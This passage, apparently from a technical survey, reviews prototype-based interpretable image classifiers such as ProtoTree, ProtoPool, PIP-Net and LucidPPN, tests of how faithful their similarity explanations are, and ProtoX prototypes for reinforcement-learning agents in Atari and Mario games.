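A tree of height nine starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues then remove the leaves that barely distinguish between species, along with the branches that lead only to them, which leaves about 202 prototypes. Following only the most probable path for each bird gives the same prediction as the whole tree 99.9% of the time. That path contains 8.3 prototypes on average, so the whole explanation fits on a page. Because prototypes no longer belong to a class, training doesn't need the cluster and separation loss terms.

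One drawback is that the tree treats the absence of a prototype as evidence at every left turn. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, point out that a tree could identify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other birds lack them too. Some of the prototypes also show background. One tree used a green leaf to distinguish gray catbirds from black terns, which usually appear against sky or water in the training photographs. Nauta and colleagues regard this as a useful discovery about the model, but it is useful only if someone inspects that branch.

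Rymarczyk and colleagues went back to the weighted sum and let species share prototypes. Prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers both have yellow feathers, for example, and ProtoPNet has to represent yellow feathers separately for each. Their model, ProtoPool, fills up to ten slots for each species from a common pool of prototypes.

Assigning a prototype to a slot is an all-or-nothing choice, while training works by small adjustments. ProtoPool therefore gives each slot a score for every prototype in the pool and converts the scores into shares with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature and applies a softmax. Without the noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the largest share is above 99.99%. The slot therefore ends up with practically one prototype, but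 training can still adjust the scores gradually before that point. A further penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score from the highest value in the grid to the highest value minus the average. In one example, a prototype of striped wings has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, for a score of 5.58. A prototype that resembles every patch of a plain blue sky scores near zero, so background is less likely to count as evidence.

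With the ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on the birds with 202 prototypes, and ProtoPNet reached 79.5% with 1,655. However, sharing prototypes between classes can lower accuracy. On a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPool scored 89.3% with 195 prototypes, while TesNet, which has ten prototypes per class, scored 92.6%.

### Several pictures for one prototype

Sharing prototypes can also make the explanations stranger. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2023) shows a case in which ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow. With one picture per prototype, the viewer cannot tell whether the two heads match in shape, texture or something else.

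ProtoConcepts turns the prototype from a point in latent space into a ball with a centre and a radius. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, and every training patch inside it serves as a picture of the prototype, so projection is unnecessary. Training encourages each image to have patches close to several prototypes of its class, instead of just one, and penalises large radii so that a ball doesn't take in unrelated things. Finally, the method removes any ball that contains no training patch.

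The method is sensitive to the starting radius. When Ma and colleagues applied it to ProtoPool with a radius of 4.0, only 61 of the 202 prototypes contained anything, and accuracy fell to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, 188 prototypes contained something and accuracy was 85.2%, close to the original ProtoPool's 85.5%.

The extra pictures can correct a natural misreading. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single picture suggests that the prototype stands for the red throat. ProtoConcepts' several pictures include throats that are not red, which suggests something broader, such as a grey head and its transition to the white breast. The viewer still has to guess what the pictures have in common.

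### PIP-Net and abstention

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) attribute part of this confusion to the cluster cost, which pulls together patches from the same class whether or not they look alike. If one class consists of pictures that contain either a sun or a dog, a model with few prototypes may well use the same prototype for both.

PIP-Net uses each channel of its encoder's output as a prototype instead of learning separate prototype vectors. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, each cell of the grid contains 768 numbers, one per prototype, and a softmax makes them sum to 1. A value of 0.9 for prototype 12 means that the patch very probably shows that prototype, and the other 767 share the remaining 0.1. A prototype's presence score for the image is its highest value over the grid.

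The network first trains without class labels, which are introduced only after this phase. The designers make two altered versions of each image and penalise the network when corresponding patches get different prototypes. They choose alterations that leave the image looking much the same to a person, so training includes a rough idea of what people see as similar. The network could avoid this penalty by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second penalty applies unless every prototype occurs somewhere in each batch of images. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this procedure makes projection unnecessary.

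PIP-Net's final layer scores each species by multiplying each prototype's presence score by a weight and adding the results. The weights can't be negative, and training drives more than 99% of them to zero. Suppose a species has weights of 5 and 3 on two prototypes. If their presence scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the species' total is 4.5 + 2.4 = 6.9. If the photograph shows a tractor and the presence scores are 0.02 and 0.01, the total is 0.13. ProtoPNet has to divide 100% probability among the species even for a tractor, but PIP-Net doesn't turn its totals into probabilities when it is in use. All the totals can therefore stay near zero, and the model can then leave the image unclassified.

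Whether the model abstains depends on how the tractor's patches are assigned to prototypes. Each patch's scores across the prototypes sum to 1, so the class totals stay low only if those scores are spread thinly or fall on prototypes without weights. In the birds model, 495 of the 768 prototypes have a weight for at least one species, which leaves about 273 that can match unfamiliar patches without raising any class total. Nauta and colleagues tested abstention on a model for 37 breeds of cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs, the model also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs as cats or dogs.

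The table compares the models on the birds. The last column gives the number of prototypes, across all species, that contribute to a single prediction.

| Model | Encoder | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, pretrained on plants and animals | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, pretrained on plants and animals | 85.5% | 202 | 202 |
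| ProtoPool with ProtoConcepts | ResNet-50, pretrained on plants and animals | 85.2% | 188 | 188 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 |

The accuracy column does not rank the designs, because accuracy also depends on the encoder. ProtoPool goes from 80.3% to 85.5% when the encoder changes from ResNet-34 to the ResNet-50 pretrained on images of many plants and animals. For this reason, *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which concerns images of the digestive tract, omits a numerical comparison with prototype networks trained end to end. In those networks the encoder changes together with the prototypes, so nobody can tell which of the two produced the result.

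### Accuracy on current encoders

A fairer test compares a prototype model with a black box that uses the same encoder. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for four datasets whose classes look much alike. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Encoder | Model | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Black box | 84.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.8 |
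| ResNet-50 | ProtoQuant | 82.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 95.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Black box | 88.4 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 95.0 |

PIP-Net scores four to five points below the black box on birds, cars and flowers, and eleven below on dogs. LucidPPN, which handles colour separately from shape and texture, comes close to the black box on cars but not on dogs or birds. ProtoQuant stays within two points of its black box on three datasets and beats it on flowers, though with an older encoder.

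ProtoQuant differs from the other two mainly in freezing the encoder. It starts from a trained classifier and learns roughly ten times as many prototypes as there are classes. It assigns each training patch to the prototype that points in the most similar direction, then moves that prototype towards its patches. It uses class labels only after that, to learn a final layer with non-negative weights like PIP-Net's. The frozen encoder probably accounts for much of the small gap, because the prototypes can use everything the black box already learned. Janusz and colleagues also object that PIP-Net's prototypes may not correspond to real training patches, and they intend their own to stay close to the data.

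Another way to narrow the gap is to allow more kinds of evidence. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) reports 87.8% on the birds for a model called CBC, against 84.3% for PIP-Net and 85.8% for ProtoViT, a prototype model for transformer-based image networks. In the same table, a version of CBC restricted to positive reasoning reaches only 28.6%. CBC evidently depends on negative reasoning, which Chen and colleagues had tried to discourage. The paper also acknowledges that its deep models are only partly interpretable because the encoder remains a black box. The same is true of ProtoPNet and its other descendants. A reader can follow the steps from the similarity scores to the class, but not from the pixels to the scores.

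Each of these datasets covers a narrow subject. On PartImageNet, which has 158 classes of more varied objects, PIP-Net scored 85% in 2023 and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent result on general images. It uses a frozen DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without labels. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday categories, a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 is right 83.4% of the time, and 83.2% of the time with DisParQ between them. On four narrower datasets, accuracy drops by at most 2.2 points.

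DisParQ learns 1,024 prototypes without labels, selects at most 16 for each image and assigns every location to exactly one of them. It also records how each part differs from its prototype, so it can represent a part both as a wheel and as a particular type of wheel. A small transformer network then combines the prototypes, their positions and these differences into a new encoding, which is the classifier's only input. All the information the classifier receives has therefore passed through the prototypes, but users can't add up each prototype's contribution to the class score, as they can with ProtoPNet or PIP-Net. For this reason, DisParQ's near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that simply adding up prototype scores would work as well on ImageNet.

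As of late 2026, classifiers can use prototypes with little loss of accuracy when the encoder is strong and stays fixed. The older practice of training the encoder and prototypes together usually lowers accuracy by several points. Elhadri and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2025, still list accuracy as an open problem, along with long and unstable training and slow predictions. They also note that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, and so different explanations.

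### Text and language models

Most of the 53 papers surveyed by Elhadri and colleagues deal with images. Only four deal with sequences, two with text, and one each with graphs, sound, video, vision combined with language, and other combinations of data types. The survey covers papers that cite ProtoPNet and appeared in 17 leading venues, so it misses prototype models published elsewhere or derived from other work, but the imbalance is too large for these omissions to explain.

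One difficulty is deciding what should count as a part of a text. In an image, a square of pixels may show a beak, and people can easily see whether two beaks are alike. A single word often means little without its context, while a whole paragraph may contain several unrelated reasons for a classification. ProtoryNet, a text model, uses whole sentences as prototypes and removes those it rarely uses. Elhadri and colleagues also cite a linguistic definition under which a prototypical sentence is an affirmative statement with an active verb in the indicative mood. This definition would exclude "Never again!", although that sentence is typical of negative customer reviews.

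Proto-LM, a framework from 2023, brings prototypes to larger language models by adding a prototype layer to a pretrained model and learning the prototypes while fine-tuning the model to classify texts. This is essentially ProtoPNet's idea with a language model as the encoder. It suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as telling good reviews from bad ones. A chatbot instead chooses one token after another from a very large vocabulary, and an example that explains one token may not help explain the next.

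Researchers have also looked for prototypes in language models not designed to use them. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) measures how accurately the encodings at each layer of six Qwen3 models can be classified by comparing them with prototypes. Accuracy peaks a few blocks before the final layer and drops sharply at the final layer in most of the models. These results reflect how the models arrange their encodings, but they don't give a chatbot user an example that explains the chatbot's answer.

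## What similarity to a prototype shows

Prototype classifiers can now come close to ordinary ones in accuracy, but people use them for the explanations. When ProtoPNet matches the head of a bird in a new photograph to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and then names that species, the viewer is supposed to learn why. The argument behind this has four premises:

1. The model computes its output only from similarity scores.
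2. A high score means that the encoder gives the two patches nearby encodings.
3. Patches with nearby encodings are alike in ways that a viewer can see.
4. The highlighted region of the photograph is what produced the score.

If all four are true, someone who sees the two patches side by side learns why the model chose the class. The first two are true by design, but the other two are empirical claims about trained networks, and either can be false.

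### A readable last step and an opaque encoder

A photograph affects ProtoPNet's output only through the similarity scores. A reader can therefore check the arithmetic and calculate what different scores would have produced, which a saliency map doesn't allow. In the earlier example with two species of sparrow, the model gave the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 96%. If the score for the clay-coloured head had been 0.69 instead of 2.40, the probability would have been 67%.

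The calculation doesn't show what change to the photograph would have lowered the score, because that depends on the encoder. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) train a version of PIP-Net to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its encoders has 28 million parameters, but the final layer, which is the readable part of the model, has only 1,536 weights, one for each pairing of the 768 prototypes with the two classes.

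The second premise follows from the formula for the score. In ProtoPNet, a score of 4 requires a squared distance of about 0.02. PIP-Net doesn't compute distances, but two patches that both score 0.9 for the same prototype must have similar encodings, because the numbers in each encoding sum to 1.

Showing a viewer that two encodings are close helps only if the viewer can see why they are close. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that people can explain decisions to each other by comparing cases because they find the cases similar for the same reasons. If a network's encodings are close for some other reason, the viewer would have to interpret the encodings themselves, which are no clearer in ProtoPNet than in any other network.

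### Patches that match without looking alike

Hoffmann and colleagues therefore require that two patches get a high similarity score exactly when they look alike to a person. They tested both directions on the bird photographs. In the first experiment, they took a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would maximise

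(average score at a chosen wrong place) − (average score at the original place)

without changing any pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People can't see the difference, but the head prototype now matches the bird's stomach, with an even higher score than it had on the head.

They tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each one, they tried to move the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% with one encoder and 93.0% with another. This criterion is generous, because if the five attempts were independent, a success rate of 41% per prototype would be enough to reach 93%. Even so, a viewer can't assume that a high score reflects a visible likeness.

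Specially designed noise misleads image networks of all kinds, including prototype models. Such noise normally makes a network give the wrong answer, but in the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, the classification stayed correct while the explanation became absurd. A prototype model can therefore classify an image correctly even when the matches behind its answer don't make sense.

One remedy, training the network on images with this sort of noise, reduced the attack's success rates to 34% and 27%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second. That is a very large loss of accuracy for explanations that an attacker can still disrupt about a third of the time.

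In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to all photographs of those species, as might happen if pictures of different species came from different sources. People barely notice the compression. ProtoPNet, trained on the mixture, correctly classified 80% to 82% of the test photographs when they had the same compression, but only 45% to 50% of the originals. It had evidently learned to use traces of compression to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to.

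The explanations did not reveal this. They showed plausible matches between parts of birds for a compressed photograph, but when the photograph was uncompressed, the scores fell sharply and different prototypes ranked highest.

Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, brought the two accuracies to within two points of each other and made the scores steadier, though not completely steady. However, designers can only do this for a problem they already know about, and people want explanations partly to discover unknown problems.

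### Car parts as bird prototypes

Prototype projection normally uses the training images, but Baniecki and Biecek tried it with images of a different subject. They trained the transformer-based model ProtoViT to classify birds, then replaced its prototypes with the closest encodings from a collection of car photographs and readjusted the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that were not in the original dataset. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs that each version classified correctly.

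| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

With the two larger encoders, the car prototypes reduced performance by only 1.5 and 2.5 points. One resulting explanation matches a bird's eye to a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Others match black wings to black car doors, or blue feathers to blue paintwork.

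These matches look almost reasonable. People who see two patches side by side and know that a model matched them tend to look for a resemblance and usually find one. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. It affects explanations with real bird prototypes just as much, but those prototypes contain no headlights to make viewers suspicious.

The way ProtoViT measures similarity may explain why accuracy fell so little. It uses the angle between encodings, so for a fixed prototype, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the patch's encoding after scaling to length 1. The final layer then takes a weighted sum of these scores. If the car prototypes point in enough different directions, the final layer can combine their scores into roughly the same class totals as the bird prototypes gave. The match isn't exact, because the model also has to choose which patches to compare.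 Still, it suggests that the prototypes can serve as little more than coordinate axes for the encodings, so high accuracy doesn't show that they represent anything relevant to the task.

The manipulation requires full access to the model, and it doesn't work on PIP-Net, which has no projection step. Car prototypes are unlikely to arise by accident, but a subtler mismatch could easily go unnoticed, since neither the model's accuracy nor the plausibility of the pictures would reveal it.

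### Measuring what drove a match

Even a sensible match can mislead a viewer who doesn't know whether colour, shape or texture mattered. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter one property of a photograph at a time and measure how far the similarity score falls. They shift the hues, reduce the saturation or contrast, distort shapes by moving pixels along a wave, or smooth away fine texture. The importance of hue for a match, for example, is

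(score on the original photograph) − (score on the photograph with shifted hues)

with both scores taken at the same place. They adjust the strength of the five alterations so that each moves the encodings by the same average distance, which makes the results comparable.

The overall importance of hue for a prototype is the average drop in similarity score when the hues of the training images are shifted, with each image weighted by its original score. Suppose that three images have scores of 4, 3 and 0.1, and that shifting the hues lowers them by 2, 1 and 0. The plain average is 1, but the weighted average is (4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0)/7.1 ≈ 1.55. The third image's low score gives it little weight, which is appropriate because it probably doesn't contain the relevant part.

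The method corrects some natural misreadings of ProtoPNet's prototypes. One prototype shows a spotted catbird's green plumage, but its matches depend on texture, contrast and shape rather than hue. Another shows webbed feet, but its matches depend mainly on hue, and the closest ones among other species have red feet. A third seems to show a red eye, but it also matches birds with black eyes because the match depends on the pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

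The result still identifies only a property, so it might show that colour mattered but not which colour. The properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can slightly change the shape. The evidence that the measurements are stable is also questionable. Nauta and colleagues conclude that the importances computed from training images and from test images don't differ significantly, but they report extremely small p-values, which in the test they used would normally indicate a significant difference.

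*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture inside the model instead of testing for colour afterwards. One branch of the network receives the photograph in greyscale, so it can use only shape and texture. The other branch receives a small colour version and processes each pixel on its own, so it can use only colour. For each part of each species, the model multiplies the two branches' scores at every location and keeps the highest product. It then averages these products over the parts to get the species' total score. If the head in a photograph scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the reader can see from the separate scores that the colour didn't fit.

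To test how much the models depend on colour, Pach and colleagues changed the hues of the bird photographs but kept their brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 53.0%. Nobody could have predicted this by looking at its patches. LucidPPN's accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 71.7%, while its greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3%. Colour therefore adds little to LucidPPN's accuracy on normal photographs, but the wrong colour can reduce it considerably, because a low colour score lowers the whole product.

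Pach and colleagues also asked 60 online workers to predict which of two species the model had chosen. Those who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's, a barely significant difference (p = 0.044). LucidPPN still mixes shape with texture, and it shares another weakness of prototype models, concerning the location of the match.

### Whether the highlighted region produced the score

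ProtoPNet's enlarged 7 × 7 map of similarity scores can be inaccurate about where a match is, because each cell depends on more than the pixels beneath it. Each layer of the encoder combines neighbouring values from the layer before. With 3 × 3 windows, a value depends on 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two, and 21 × 21 after ten. Layers that shrink the image make this area, called the receptive field, grow much faster. In a deep encoder, it can cover the entire photograph.

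Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it. To test the highlighted regions, they deleted up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels that the map marked as most important, and averaged the share of the score that remained as they did so. If those pixels produced the score, deleting them should make it fall sharply.

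For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, removing the pixels highlighted by the enlarged map left 98% of the score on average, so those pixels were almost irrelevant. Removing the pixels highlighted by prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the score back through the encoder to the pixels, left 77%. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet, where 39% remained with the enlarged map and 31% with PRP, probably because those photographs were cropped to the bird and even a poor map would highlight some of it.

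The choice of map also determines which prototypes seem to show background. In the enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes lie almost entirely outside the bird, but with PRP only 0.5% do, which is a single prototype. An earlier ProtoTree seemed to use a green leaf to tell gray catbirds from black terns. Xu-Darme and colleagues didn't examine that case, but their result gives good reason to doubt that the model was comparing the leaf. The opposite error is also possible, and they cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise maps hid a real dependence on an irrelevant visual artefact.

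In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only the pixels outside the highlighted region. They searched for the changes that would most reduce the score of the best-matching prototype. If the region alone produced the score, these changes would have no effect.

They also tried to correct the problem in training. Their method runs each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. A second technique covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The table shows results for each original model and its best corrected version. The shift is the percentage of the old and new regions' combined area that the two regions don't share.

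| Model | Version | Shift of the region | Drop in the score | Accuracy before and after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Original | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Corrected | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | Original | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet | Corrected | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Original | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
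| ProtoPool | Corrected | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Original | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | Corrected | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, and an ordinary change of background would presumably matter less. The correction is still impressive for ProtoPNet because it does not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the double pass makes training about 40% longer, and the correction does little for ProtoPool.

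*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) takes another approach, restricting what each cell can depend on by using an encoder with a limited receptive field. The paper tests a map by restoring the pixels of an image in order of importance until the similarity score returns to its original value. If a cell depends on only a quarter of the image, and the map is faithful, at most a quarter of the pixels should be enough to restore the score. The paper's maps did better on this test than both enlarged maps and PRP.

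*Keep the Faith* (2023) replaces the enlarged map with estimated Shapley values, which divide the similarity score among the pixels. A pixel's share is the average change in the score when that pixel is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the pixels. In every experiment, this method did more than a thousand times better than ProtoPNet's maps on a measure of how far the score falls when the most important pixels are removed. A ratio that large probably means ProtoPNet's maps scored close to zero, so it is stronger evidence that those maps were bad than that the new ones are good.

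An accurate map locates the evidence without identifying it. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that a model can use evidence from the bird and still rely on a feature that no person would recognise. Even with better maps, they could not understand some of the matches.

### Redundant, ambiguous and background prototypes

Some problems come from the set of prototypes a model has learned. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues divide these into problems with the number of prototypes and problems with their quality. Quality covers what a prototype means and whether its matches make sense to people, whose judgements of similarity often differ from the model's similarity scores.

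Models with a fixed number of prototypes per class tend to learn duplicates. In a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each species, Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs with identical encodings and another 93 that were nearly identical. Most of the nearly identical pairs also depended on the same visual properties.

Duplicate prototypes lengthen the explanation and can make even its readable last step misleading to someone who looks at one prototype at a time. Suppose that two prototypes always receive the same score s. Weights of 1 and 1 contribute 2s to the class, but so do weights of 3 and −1. In the second case, a reader would conclude that one prototype is strong evidence for the species and the other is evidence against it, although both receive the same score on every photograph. Baniecki and Biecek found contradictory weights of this kind in their model with car prototypes.

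Sharing prototypes between classes or pruning them reduces duplication, but having too few makes some ambiguous, like the single prototype for both a sun and a dog. According to Elhadri and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to find the best number. Showing prototypes as rectangular image patches adds to the ambiguity. In a ProtoPNet that distinguishes cheap neighbourhoods from expensive ones, each patch contains so many things that the viewer can't tell which affects the price.

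A background prototype may be an error in the map, as most of ProtoTree's apparently were, but it can also reveal a real fault in the model. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from a PIP-Net trained on skin lesions. One of its prototypes for "benign" shows the coloured patches that appear in some photographs of benign lesions but never in photographs of malignant ones. A developer who sees this prototype can tell that the model has learned a shortcut. The JPEG experiment also involved a shortcut, but the compression traces were faint and spread over the whole image, so no image patch could make them visible.

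## Prototypical states of a reinforcement-learning agent

When a classifier matches one bird's head to another, viewers can judge the match by eye, because birds of the same species look alike. An agent's states are harder to judge this way, because the best action depends on what is about to happen. In the video game Super Mario Bros., an agent may make Mario run towards a green pipe in one frame and jump in the next, although the two frames are almost identical. Later it makes him jump over a hole, which looks nothing like a pipe.

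*ProtoX* (Ragodos et al., 2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Visual similarity is how much two states look alike. Two states have scenario similarity if the agent takes the same action in both for similar reasons. The pipe and the hole have scenario similarity but little visual similarity. The last frame of the run and the first frame of the jump look alike but belong to different scenarios.

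ProtoX learns from recordings of the agent's states and actions, which don't include its reasons for acting. When ProtoX groups the pipe and the hole together, the recordings show that the agent takes the same action at both, but the idea that it does so for the same reason is partly the viewer's interpretation.

### How ProtoX learns its prototypes

Ragodos and colleagues first record 30,000 state-action pairs while the trained agent plays. Each state consists of the few most recent frames. ProtoX then learns to predict the action from the state, a form of imitation called behavioural cloning. It can do this without accessing the agent's internals or playing the game itself.

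The encoder comes first, and it learns visual similarity by comparing moments in the recordings. For each state s, the training procedure picks three others:

- a, which is close to s in time and has the same action
- b, which is also close to s in time but has a different action
- c, which is far from s in time

With d² for the squared distance between two encodings, the training cost is

max(d²(s, a) − d²(s, b) + m₁, 0) + max(d²(s, a) − d²(b, c) + m₂, 0)

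where m₁ and m₂ are fixed margins. Suppose that m₁ is 1, a is at a squared distance of 0.5 from s, and b is at 0.8. The first term is then 0.7, and it reaches zero only when b is at least 1.5 away. The encoder therefore has to separate the last frame of the run from the first frame of the jump, even though they look alike. A further cost makes it retain enough information to reconstruct the frames. The result is mostly visual, but it already depends on the actions too.

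Ragodos and colleagues then freeze the encoder. For a state in which Mario is jumping over a hole, the 30 nearest states in its latent space all show him jumping over a hole. To let the pipe in as well, they add a linear layer, which multiplies each encoding by a matrix A. Training penalises

‖AᵀA − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. If this were exactly zero, A would be an isometry, a transformation such as a rotation that leaves every distance unchanged. A small penalty therefore keeps most of what the encoder learned about appearance. After this layer, the 30 nearest states to the jump over the hole include jumps over a green pipe.

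The penalty also limits how much scenario similarity the layer can add. An exact isometry would leave each state's neighbours unchanged, so A can move the pipe closer to the hole only to the extent that it departs from an isometry. The penalty's weight, which the designers have to tune, therefore affects how far a match can depart from what a viewer would see.

ProtoX next learns several prototypes for each action. The similarity score of a state and a prototype at distance d is

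exp(−0.05 d)

which is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 10 and 0.08 at distance 50. For every action, a final layer computes a weighted sum of all the scores, and the action with the highest total becomes the prediction. In one example, Mario stands in front of a pipe and the action "right and jump" wins with a total of 27.8. Three of the prototypes behind it show a pipe, a hole and a brick that Mario is about to hit from below. No single score can exceed 1, so a total that high must owe a lot to the weights, and a reader needs to see them along with the pictures.

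The training objective uses ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs, with actions instead of bird species as the classes. Another term keeps every prototype close to at least one recorded state, which makes projection less disruptive. Projection happens every 25 passes through the data.

After the last projection, many prototypes are the same recorded state. ProtoX merges these copies and gives the remaining prototype their combined weights. Merging doesn't change any prediction, because identical prototypes always receive identical scores. It also removes the contradictory weights that duplicates can have. On the first level of Super Mario Bros., merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that some similar prototypes can remain.

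### How closely ProtoX follows the agent

The experiments cover Pong, two levels of Super Mario Bros., and Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. For comparison, Ragodos and colleagues trained an ordinary image network to imitate the same agents without prototypes. They also tested both models at "flip points", where the agent's action differs from its previous one. Agents often repeat an action for many frames, so a model can score well overall while failing to predict when the action changes.

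| Game | Prototypes after merging | Fidelity of ProtoX | Fidelity of ordinary network | ProtoX at flip points | Ordinary network at flip points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

The prototypes lower fidelity by three percentage points on average. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but the gaps of ten points or more at flip points in Seaquest and on level 8-3 are less likely to be. On level 8-3, ProtoX predicts the wrong action at 11% of flip points, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. People are most likely to ask about the agent's actions at flip points, and when ProtoX predicts the wrong action, its prototypes explain something that the agent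 didn't do.

ProtoX did much better than VIPER, an earlier method that imitates an agent with a decision tree. VIPER agreed with the agent 45% of the time on Pong and 31% on Seaquest. Because VIPER can't read images, Ragodos and colleagues gave it features extracted from the games, such as the coordinates of the ball. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of features as much as the difference between trees and prototypes.

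To interpret a prototype, Ragodos and colleagues overlay the 60 states most similar to it. One prototype for "fire" in Seaquest shows the submarine shooting at an enemy coming in from the right, and the overlay also has enemies on the right. A prototype for "up" shows the submarine with rescued divers and no enemies in front, which they interpret as surfacing for oxygen. But the overlaid states vary in oxygen level and number of divers. They share the submarine's approximate position, so the interpretation may come from knowing the rules of the game.

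### An agent that never jumps

Ragodos and colleagues also trained a bad Mario agent, which never jumps and always dies at the first Goomba, a walking enemy. They fitted a new ProtoX to its recordings and used it to explain why the agent runs into the Goomba. The prototype nearest to this encounter was a state from the start of the level, with no obstacles in sight. When they masked parts of the prototype to see which affected the similarity score, only the sky seemed to matter. With a good agent, ProtoX matched the same encounter to a state in which Mario jumps to hit a brick and kill a Goomba, and the area around Mario mattered most.

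They conclude that the bad agent fails because it looks only at the sky. The evidence doesn't support this, because the masking shows what ProtoX's similarity score depends on, and ProtoX has its own encoder. Two agents that behave identically produce identical recordings, so they would get the same ProtoX, apart from randomness in training, even if they worked differently inside. For example, one agent might fail to detect Goombas, while another might detect them but never have learned that jumping helps. In both cases the recordings would contain no jumps, and nothing in them would train ProtoX to respond to the Goomba. The diagnosis is useful as a description of behaviour, since it shows that the agent treats a state with an enemy like one without, but finding out why would require looking inside the agent.

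ProtoX had a different weakness in Seaquest. The agent had learned to fire at enemies before they appeared on the screen, so some prototypes show the submarine shooting at nothing. Ragodos and colleagues admit that ProtoX doesn't show users that the agent is anticipating enemies. Choosing better images wouldn't fix this, because the enemies appear only a few steps after the shot.

If a simulator is available, an explanation can show possible futures directly. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) builds a tree of them by repeatedly sampling actions from the policy and simulating the states they lead to. For the submarine, the tree could include the enemy's arrival. This method needs access to both the policy and the simulator, whereas ProtoX works from recordings alone.

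### Policies trained on prototypical states

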